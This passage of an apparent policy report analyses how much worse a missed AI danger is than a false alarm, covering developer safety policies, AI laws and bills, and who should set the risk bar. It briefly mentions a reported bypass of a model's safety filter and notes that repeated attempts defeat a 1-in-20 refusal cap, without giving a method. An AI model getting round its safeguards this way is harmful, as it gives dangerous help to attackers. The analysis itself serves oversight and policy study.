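On that evidence, the suspension looks like a false alarm, but later events can't confirm it. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, so the model that returned differed slightly from the one the government had suspended. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that the company had agreed to look for and deal with security risks. Supporters of the order can say that it produced a safer model.

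Besides the 18 days without the model, the episode led to a stricter cut-off and a lasting increase in small false alarms, because the new filter blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says it will try to reduce these false alarms.

Anthropic objected more broadly to the standard itself. It believes that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such techniques, and that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow bypass, nearly all new releases would stop. Such a rule would in effect allow no misses. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The criteria would be how much the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon report would have scored low on the first criterion.

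### Pausing only with a lead

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

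As in the argument about rivals, the case for this change is that a pause achieves less, and gives up more of the developer's lead, if a less careful competitor is close behind. The previous version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without them, on the grounds that the extra risk from Anthropic "would be small".

Stelling and colleagues criticise such clauses, which they also found in OpenAI's policy, because they tie the standard to what competitors do rather than to the level of risk. If several developers have them, standards can fall a long way without any developer choosing a large reduction. Suppose each developer in turn allows itself to be 10% riskier than the riskiest so far. After ten such steps, the riskiest developer is about 2.6 times as risky as the riskiest one was at the start. Stelling and colleagues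 assessed the older version of Anthropic's policy, but their objection applies more strongly to the new one, because the condition now covers pausing as well as safeguards.

The condition also means that the same model could be too dangerous to continue with in one year and acceptable in another, depending on how fast competitors are moving. A developer is poorly placed to judge its own lead, since it can't see its rivals' unreleased models and has a commercial reason to think those rivals are close behind.

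The new policy allows Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and the six-week delay came when Amodei considered the leading companies only a few months apart. But competitors and regulators can rely less on a voluntary delay than on a promise made in advance.

### What cost ratio do these bars imply?

Calculating L from these bars requires knowing what probability each one stands for. "Cannot rule out" might mean a probability above 5%, which implies an L of 19, or above 0.1%, which implies an L of 999.

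Even if we know the probability a developer assigned, one decision gives only a limit on L. Suppose Anthropic thought there was a 10% chance that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Choosing the stronger safeguards would then show that its L was at least 9, but it might have made the same choice with an L of 9,000. That L would also apply only to the choice between stronger and weaker safeguards, since Anthropic released the model either way.

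xAI came closest to publishing a usable number. Its 2025 policy sets a condition for releasing a model, which the post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes: the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries". This is a cap of 5% on the miss rate. A second condition requires the model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The post calls both thresholds nearly meaningless and says that xAI didn't report whether it had met the first. (xAI published a new policy in June 2026.)

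A cap of 1 in 20 is weak protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance of getting at least one. So a filter that stops 19 out of 20 requests may stop far fewer than 19 out of 20 groups, and the requirement in the fictional biological risk model above was to stop groups.

The cap also doesn't determine L, which is how many times worse it is to answer one harmful request than to refuse one harmless request. The following table shows the L for which a 5% miss rate would be best, assuming the scores follow bell curves.

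| Share of requests that are harmful | d′ = 2.12 | d′ = 3 | d′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.24 |
| 1 in 20 | 66 | 29 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 34,500 | about 15,400 | about 2,400 |

A developer could set the same cap whether it considers answering a harmful request tens of thousands of times as bad as refusing a harmless one, or less bad than that. For a given share of harmful requests, a better filter implies that the developer gives misses less relative weight (a lower L), because it could have caught more harmful requests by refusing only a few more harmless ones and chose not to.

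If a developer published how often its filter blocks harmless requests, how often it misses harmful ones, and roughly what share of requests are harmful, outsiders could find the right cell in the table. The policies that Stelling and colleagues studied set almost no numerical targets for safeguards. xAI's draft policy contained numerical capability thresholds, which Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded on hacking tests. The final policy, published that August, left out those thresholds.

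## Whom does the law let set the bar?

Safety policies bind developers only loosely unless a law makes them enforceable. The important questions about such a law are who defines unacceptable danger, who judges whether a system meets that definition, and who can stop a release the developer wants. Under the main laws passed so far, the developer does most of the defining and judging.

### The laws passed so far

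| | Who defines unacceptable danger | Who judges the evidence | Who can overrule a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The developer, for kinds of risk named in the Act and code | The developer, then the European Commission | The Commission |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, in a published framework | The developer | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer, in a published framework | The developer | Nobody |

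The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Under its Safety and Security chapter, each developer writes and justifies its own criteria for accepting a risk, leaves a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the model meets them. The code sets no common maximum probability of harm.

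Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to check these judgements. It can run its own evaluations, require more safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can require safeguards only if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, so the burden of proof is largely on the Commission once a model is on the market.

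Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework containing their own thresholds, follow it and report serious incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but it can't block a release.

The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 seems to follow the same pattern. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

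The federal government relies mainly on voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The White House accord of September 2026 adds internal and external auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire their external auditors.

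The government can stop a model even without an AI safety law. In June it used export controls against Claude Fable 5, and outsiders had to guess what bar the model had failed to meet. Hashim and colleagues think that a bill requiring federal approval before each release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, the current review is not entirely voluntary.

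### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The same figures appear in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July.

These numbers define how severe the harm must be, but not how probable it must be or how much proof anyone needs. On probability, both texts require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", so a developer that puts the chance of such an incident at 1 in 1,000 can't tell from the definition whether to release its model. The definition also puts an accident that injures 51 people in the same category as a pandemic.

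One exclusion in the FRONTIER Act affects the argument that holding a model back is pointless because a rival will release one like it. Information that a model gives out doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if it is already public in a similar form, but the public source must be something "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore couldn't excuse its model's answers by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same ones. (The bill also refers to weapons "assistance that is not publicly available", which might leave some room for that argument.)

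### A federal bar that counts benefits

The FRONTIER Act comes closer than the state laws to the cost calculation in this report's running example. Its sponsors define an acceptable level of protection as one that makes a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The largest developers would have to hire a private verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether they meet this standard.

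The bill's test compares releasing the model with getting none of its benefits. It leaves out a delay, which would give up only some of them. In the earlier case, a miss does as much harm as the system does good in 1,000 months. If people would use the system for two years, its benefits outweigh its risk when the probability of danger is below about 2.3%. But if a six-month hold would remove the danger, the developer should hold the system at any probability above 0.6%. A system with a 1% chance of being dangerous would pass the bill's test even though a delay would be better.

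The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that is present or impending. This standard differs from the test of benefits against risks, so a model could fail that test without giving the Secretary grounds to stop it.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. This order would expire after 45 days, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court.

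It makes sense to require less evidence for a shorter order. In the same example, if 45 days were enough to remove the danger, L would be about 667 and the stopping probability 0.15%. If it took 90 days, L would be about 333 and the probability 0.3%. The Secretary also couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts, which prevents repeated orders from adding up to a long hold on weak evidence.

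Under the bill, the verification organisations could lose their licence if models they had approved turned out to be too risky, unless they had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored their advice. The bill contains no matching penalty for rejecting a safe model. But developers would choose and pay the organisations, so one that raised many false alarms might lose customers.

### Other bills before Congress

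Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the federal bills. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline in November. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before each release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes another bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

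| Bill | Who defines unacceptable danger | Who judges the evidence | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Congress sets the general test, developers set thresholds | Licensed private organisations | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| SAFE AI Act | The government, in safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent organisations | The regulator, by refusing approval |
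| AI Kill Switch Act | Congress, by listing the incidents covered | Homeland Security | Homeland Security |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress, by computing power | Nobody, until a federal review process exists | Congress |

The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts set opposite defaults. If the tests of a model were inconclusive, the MONITOR Act would keep it unreleased for lack of approval, while the FRONTIER Act would let the developer release it unless the Secretary could show an imminent risk. The default matters most when tests are weak, as does the choice between "safe" and "dangerous" as the hypothesis.

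Under the Kill Switch Act, the government would act only after something had gone wrong. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that attack, because it began inside a test of an unreleased model.

According to Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the Sanders–Casar bill would restrict systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process is working, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. This initial limit is based on the amount of computing used in training rather than on safety tests. Computing is easier to measure than danger, but it is a crude substitute, because the limit would cover a large, harmless model and could miss a smaller one trained to help with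 weapons.

Any of these bills would be hard to pass. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but he considers it much harder to get the 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes needed to override a presidential veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the likely veto as an opportunity for lighter rules that address the main dangers without sacrificing innovation.

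The bills also differ from earlier drafts on whether states may set a stricter bar. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is revising the bill to override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

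### Amodei's proposal and its critics

On 30 November, Dario Amodei called for a federal law requiring AI models to be tested. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed outsiders would run the tests, and the authorities could block a model's training or deployment if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. He also wants states to remain free to set stricter rules.

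On Hashim's (2026) reading, this is a change from the draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim argued that the leaked draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

The blogger thezvi supports requiring developers to publish risk assessments, but asks who would audit the assessments and decide whether they are good enough. Amodei's limits raise the same questions, because somebody has to choose the limits and decide which safeguards each ability requires. A law that left both choices to developers would change little.

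Other critics want a stricter bar. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), safety experts object that the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Casar calls for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". The rest of the industry and Washington have also shown little sign of support. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

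### What a fine does to the cost ratio

A fine for releasing a dangerous system raises the developer's own L. The developer in the earlier example pays for 2% of the damage and keeps 20% of the benefits. If it earns $1 billion a month from the system, a six-month hold costs it $6 billion. A miss costs it $100 billion, so without a fine its L is about 17, compared with 167 for society.

| Fine for a miss | Developer's L |
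|---|---|
| None | 16.7 |
| $1 million | 16.7 |
| $1 million a day for a year | 16.7 |
| 3% of a $60 billion turnover | 17.0 |
| $900 billion | 167 |

Even if the developer were certain to be caught, the fines in these laws would barely change its decision. A $1 million fine is 0.1% of the smallest amount of property damage that counts as catastrophic.

Legal liability could do more. Hashim and colleagues say the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If that liability raised this developer's share of the damage from 2% to 20%, and the developer could pay the $1 trillion, its L would match society's.

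Many of the fines are also for something other than missing a danger. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework or failing to report an incident. A developer that releases a dangerous system may owe nothing if it followed a lax framework. A stricter framework contains more promises that the developer could be fined for breaking, so the fines could discourage strict promises. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and thezvi takes this as evidence that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real".

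These laws do not appear to penalize anyone for a false alarm. The developer bears part of the cost through lost revenue, but an official who wrongly stops a model bears none of it. The FRONTIER Act's time limits, hearings and court review come closest to an exception, because they make a mistaken order harder to keep in place. Trahan's summary mentions no compensation for a developer whose model turns out to be safe.

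Fines for defying an order are meant instead to make a hold effective. They can reach $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act and $20 million a day under the Kill Switch Act. The developer in the example earns about $33 million a day, so it could pay either fine and still make money by ignoring the order. The FRONTIER Act also makes wilful violations a crime, which would be the stronger deterrent.

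## Who is entitled to say how much worse a miss is?

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla review the same system in the running example. They accept the same 5% base rate and the same error rates for the test, but they disagree about L:

| Reviewer | L | After a clean result (0.65% chance of danger) | After a flag (19.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | Release | Release |
| Ben | 100 | Release | Hold |
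| Carla | 1,000 | Hold | Hold |

They have all read the evidence correctly, but they disagree about how bad the harm would be, how much a delay matters and whose losses count.

A better test would make them agree more often. With the improved test (a d′ of 3), a flagged system would have a 32% chance of being dangerous, and all three would hold it. But the odds of danger after a clean result would still be 1 to 425, so Carla would hold a system that Ana and Ben would release. She would release it too only if a dangerous system were at most about a fiftieth as likely as a safe one to get a clean result. Until tests are that good, the decision has to follow one person's L.

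### Developers

A developer knows more than anyone else about what its unreleased models can do, how well its safeguards work and how much a delay would hurt it. It also makes the first decisions, often before outsiders know a model exists.

Most of this knowledge concerns the probability of danger, though, not how much weight the developer should give the deaths of strangers. The developer also has a conflict of interest, since its private L can be a tenth of society's, as in the earlier example. An expert quoted in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* observes that those who develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. The public seems to be aware of this conflict. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that only 23% of Australians trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

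Developers can reply that they have sometimes been stricter than the law required, as when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. But nobody could have overruled OpenAI if it had used a lower L and released the model.

### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that developers and AI safety organisations have already taken over this judgement. Governments have not agreed how much risk from AI is acceptable. On the paper's account, technologists have set their own tolerances instead, and justify them by pointing to an arms race with China and to speculative "existential" risks.

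Khlaaf and Myers West call the result "safety revisionism". They mean that people in AI use established engineering terms, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", in new and vaguer senses, so that a system seems to meet standards it doesn't. Their main concern is military AI, where they fear lower standards will endanger soldiers and civilians.

They contrast this with the views of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later pioneered the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr thought a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring risk. He considered it a sign of autocracy when technical experts also decide how much risk society should accept.

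Part of the charge is hard to deny, because none of the twelve developers in the SaferAI study states how much risk it will tolerate, even though each accepts some risk whenever it releases a model.

But the charge fits some of its targets better than others. A fear of extinction makes L larger and the bar stricter. The argument about an arms race loosens the bar by making a false alarm worse, and many people who fear extinction reject that argument. Some researchers in the field also disclaim the authority they are accused of seizing. Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, call regulators the "most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. Until governments define them, a developer has to use some threshold of its own.

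Older thresholds would not settle the matter either. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people (0.01%), which is close to the risks of everyday life. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is equivalent to about 0.005% a year, half of Starr's limit. The AI experts' median is equivalent to about 0.04% a year, four times the limit. Whether AI passes therefore depends on whose forecast we believe. A limit on each person's risk also treats the end of humanity as no worse than the same number of separate deaths.

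### Can scientists leave the costs to someone else?

Starr's division of labour assumes that experts can measure a risk without judging how bad it would be to get the measurement wrong. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that they can't. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. (Neyman and Pearson had left the same balance to "the investigator".)

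If Rudner is right, scientists have a claim to set L because they can't do their work without setting it. One objection is that they have no special expertise in ethics and don't represent the public. MacGillivray (2019) describes this objection in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* and notes that many of Rudner's successors would have scientists get their values from the public, for example through citizen juries.

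Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses; they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. In the running example, an evaluator would report only that a clean result is one-eighth as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one. Ana, Ben and Carla could each apply their own L to that figure, and the evaluator wouldn't have to put a value on a life.

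Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, objects that scientists make risky choices long before they have a result to report. They choose a method, decide which data are sound and interpret what they find, and a mistake in any of these can hurt people. Her example is research on whether dioxin, a toxic chemical, causes cancer in laboratory animals. A stricter significance level reduces false alarms that can lead to needless regulation, but increases misses that can harm public health. Policymakers may never learn that scientists made this choice.

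AI evaluators face choices like these. Suppose an evaluator estimated the test's detection rate at 90% because it flagged 27 of 30 models known to be dangerous. The evaluator also tested two borderline models, which passed, but left them out because it was unclear whether they were dangerous. Counting them as dangerous would lower the detection rate to 27 out of 32, or 84%. The odds of danger after a clean result would then be 1 to 97 instead of 1 to 152, and Ben should hold the system instead of releasing it.

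In 2013 the philosopher Gregor Betz defended Jeffrey's side, arguing that scientists can make their uncertainty explicit instead of settling it by a value judgement. MacGillivray finds this persuasive and recommends using several models, checking how much the results depend on uncertain choices, and passing all of this on to whoever applies the values. Here the evaluator would report that the odds are between 1 to 97 and 1 to 152. Ana and Carla would make the same decision anywhere in that range, and only people with an L between 97 and 152 would need to argue about the borderline models.

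This works when an evaluator can easily do the calculation both ways. It helps less with choices that take time or money, such as which languages to test in, how many skilled attackers to hire and when to stop trying to bring out a hidden ability. The evaluator can describe those choices but can't report the results of tests that nobody ran.

Small choices also add up. Including the two borderline models raises the odds of danger by a factor of about 1.6. An evaluator who made four cautious choices of that size would raise the odds about sixfold, which has the same effect as multiplying everyone's L by six. Consistently lenient choices would have the opposite effect, and an evaluator who depends on the developer for work might make them without noticing.

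Software can also conceal a choice of L. *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?* (Silk, 2021) discusses Koray Karaca's work on training models to classify things, such as scans that may show cancer. The modeller can give different errors different weights or treat them all alike. Treating them alike amounts to choosing an L of 1, though it may sound neutral.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that scientists should keep social values out of their standards of evidence. Their reason is that people can eventually settle disagreements about evidence by finding more of it, but may never settle disagreements about social values. They also distinguish accepting a scientific claim from acting on it. That distinction is harder to maintain when a company commissions a test to decide whether to release a product.

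A more practical remedy is to take many choices away from individual evaluators. MacGillivray points out that in many areas of regulation, rules or conventions already specify the significance level, the preferred model and how much weight each kind of evidence gets. Whoever writes such rules still has to weigh the two errors, but an institution can do that openly, before anyone knows which company's AI model will benefit. Evaluators would then have little enough discretion for Jeffrey's division of labour to be useful.

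### Governments, courts and insurers

If evaluators report only the evidence, someone else has to supply L. The case for regulators and legislatures setting it is that a release imposes risks on the whole population, and they have the authority to make binding rules on its behalf. They can also consult the public first, as Koessler and colleagues note that American nuclear regulators did.

One objection is that officials don't know enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of national security professionals in which some respondents complained that senior officials lack technical expertise and rely on industry for it. Critics also say drug regulators fear visible misses more than invisible false alarms, and officials judging AI systems may do the same.

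The first objection is weaker if someone else measures the danger, because deciding how bad a pandemic would be compared with six months' delay takes little technical knowledge. The second is a reason for legislators to set L, or at least a range for it, before a particular case comes up. They have not yet done so, and the laws mostly leave developers to define unacceptable danger.

Forecasters think governments will become more involved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both give a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

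Courts and insurers could price misses without anyone agreeing on L beforehand. If developers had to pay for all the damage they caused, they would have their own reasons to avoid it, and an insurer with money at stake would have a reason to estimate the risk honestly.

This approach is weak because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose the developer in the earlier example is worth $500 billion, a six-month hold costs it $6 billion, and a miss would do $5 trillion of damage. Even with full liability, its L could be at most 500/6, or about 83. That is half of society's L of 167, and it would still be 83 if the damage were a hundred times as great. After a clean test, an insurer would charge at least $3.3 billion for $500 billion of cover. That is less than the cost of the hold, so the developer would buy the insurance and release the system.

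Extinction is the extreme case for liability, since nobody would be left to sue or to pay. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Jason Matheny, who describes extinction risks as market failures because a person who pays to reduce them gets no perceptible benefit in return. Liability can still help if the precautions that prevent smaller accidents also prevent catastrophes. Courts could also award damages above the actual harm when an accident was nearly much worse.

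### How much risk would people accept?

The public has a strong claim to set L, because it would bear most of the harm from a miss and most of the lost benefits from a false alarm. But most surveys measure how likely people think a disaster is, which doesn't give a value for L.

Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico in September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* comments that majority opinion is not a good guide to reality on this issue. That is a fair objection to using the poll as a forecast, but it has less force against asking people what risk they would accept, because they know their own preferences well.

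Surveys of specialists often have the same limitation, because they ask how likely a disaster is and not how much risk is acceptable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers, in one of three versions of a question about extinction, how likely they thought it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The median answer from 1,321 researchers was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard, and their mean answer was 50.5%. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to take part in the researchers' survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. Even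 without these problems, someone who expects a 5% risk may be willing to accept 10%, or only 0.01%.

The Australian survey that Noetel describes comes closer to measuring L. It asked 933 people about trade-offs, and we can convert two of the results into cost ratios:

| Answer | What it implies for those who gave it |
|---|---|
| Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and 20 more years of life | A catastrophe is at least 99 times as bad as losing those benefits |
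| 80% would support a 10-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5% | A catastrophe is at least 22 times as bad as a 10-year delay |

If the harm from a delay is proportional to its length, a catastrophe that is 22 times as bad as a 10-year delay is about 440 times as bad as a six-month one. People whose L is about 440 would hold a system in the running example even after a clean test, if a six-month delay would remove the danger.

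The first answer is more cautious than a wish to live longer would explain. In Bostrom's calculation, a person who cared only about their own life expectancy should accept a 33% risk of death for 20 more years of life. The Australians who refused 1% may have been thinking about their children or the survival of humanity, or may have doubted that AI would deliver the benefits. Some of them might refuse any risk, which would make their L infinite.

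Noetel, who favours stricter regulation, doesn't give the exact wording of these questions in his article. He also reports that 94% of respondents expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and that it is 4,000 times riskier even by the lower expert estimates. This comparison is less informative than the trade-offs, because nobody told the respondents what society would have to give up to make AI as safe as flying.

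The Institute for Security and Technology's survey usefully asked people to compare the risk they expect with the risk they would accept. It defined an AI catastrophe as one that kills at least 10 million people, and 61% of respondents thought the chance of one was at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. Only 40% put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5% or more. If both questions referred to the same chance, at least 21% of respondents must have had a threshold below 5%, which implies an L above 19. The institute's announcement gives neither the median threshold nor the number of respondents. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey.

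When surveys ask about policy, the answers depend a lot on the options:

- In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted to continue and 22% didn't know. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk of extinction, at least 15% saw such a risk and still didn't choose a pause.
- In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proves it safe. Those words put the burden of proof on developers.
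- The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters. A majority preferred safety measures to either a ban or no rules.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

These results suggest that most Americans want more caution, but they aren't enough for a regulator to decide whether to hold a system that has a 0.65% chance of being dangerous.

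Even if a survey asked everyone for their L, someone would have to combine the answers. The average for Ana, Ben and Carla is 368, which would mean holding every system, a policy only Carla prefers. If they instead voted between pairs of policies, following the test would beat both "release all" and "hold all" by two votes to one. A vote gives the same result as using the median L, which is Ben's 100. Using the median also gives people less reason to exaggerate. If Carla claimed an L of 10,000, the average would rise to 3,368, but the median would not change.

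Deliberation could make the answers better informed. A citizen jury could hear from evaluators and developers, discuss the downsides of a hold and then choose a range for L. MacGillivray says that such exercises have mostly dealt with values and how to frame the question, and have not asked the public to interpret the evidence. That focus would suit this purpose well. A jury would also differ from the usual consultation among specialists. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for instance, drew on two workshops with experts from universities, industry, civil society and government, whom the public had not chosen.

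### People who have no vote

A majority can accept a risk that falls mainly on someone else. Koessler and colleagues mention consent as another possible test of whether a risk is acceptable. As an example of protecting particular groups, they cite oil and gas facilities in the United States, which have to meet stricter limits on the risk to places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

Requiring everyone's consent would let the most cautious person veto every release, and the same rule would ban cars. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a weaker condition, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone gains from being able to travel. An AI release might fail this condition if the people most exposed to attacks were the least able to use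 the system. Hansson's condition doesn't produce a value of L, but it takes into account who bears the risk and who benefits, which the average L leaves out.

Most people exposed to the risk live outside the country that makes the decision. Suppose a country would suffer 4% of the damage from a miss and receive 25% of the benefits of a release. If the world's L is 167, the country's own L is only about 27, so it would release a cleared system that the world should hold back. Even a perfectly democratic government could make this mistake, for the same reason as a developer that ignores harm to outsiders.

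No survey can reach people who are not yet born. Under the earlier assumptions about extinction, counting them raises L for a six-month hold from 82 to about 2,000, so whether to count them can matter more than anything the living say about their own interests. But nobody can check whether someone who claims to speak for future generations represents them accurately. Future people could also benefit from AI, so an advocate for them would not always favour a hold.

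### When the least cautious developer decides

If a country or a company settles on an L, others may not follow it. If Ana, Ben and Carla each ran a developer with the same system, Ana would release it whatever the test showed. Her L would then in effect apply to everyone.

In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called a related problem the unilateralist's curse. (Thomas Douglas is not the philosopher of science discussed above.) They showed that it can arise even if everyone has the same values and good intentions. Suppose five developers have the same dangerous system, and each independently applies the test from the running example. Each has a 10% chance of a clean result, so the chance that at least one gets a clean result and releases the system is 41%.

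They propose that each party be less willing to act alone than its own judgement suggests. If the five developers shared their results and released the system only when at least three tests were clean, the chance of releasing a dangerous system would fall from 41% to 0.9%. But they would also hold back 5.8% of safe systems, instead of almost none.

Sharing results doesn't help when the developers disagree about values. The more developers there are, the lower the lowest L among them is likely to be. Suppose L follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 100 and a value of 10 at one standard deviation below the median. The lowest L would typically be about 27 among two developers, 7 among five and 3 among ten. The outcome depends on the least careful developer, so persuading the average one to be more careful would change little. Only an agreement or a law that binds the least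 careful developer would help.

Giving several bodies the power to stop a release creates the opposite problem. If three regulators each ran the test independently and any of them could block the system, they would block 49% of safe systems instead of 20%. If a developer could not separate the users under the most cautious regulator's authority from everyone else, that regulator's L would also apply to people outside its authority. The US order barring foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, for example, led Anthropic to withdraw the model from Americans too.
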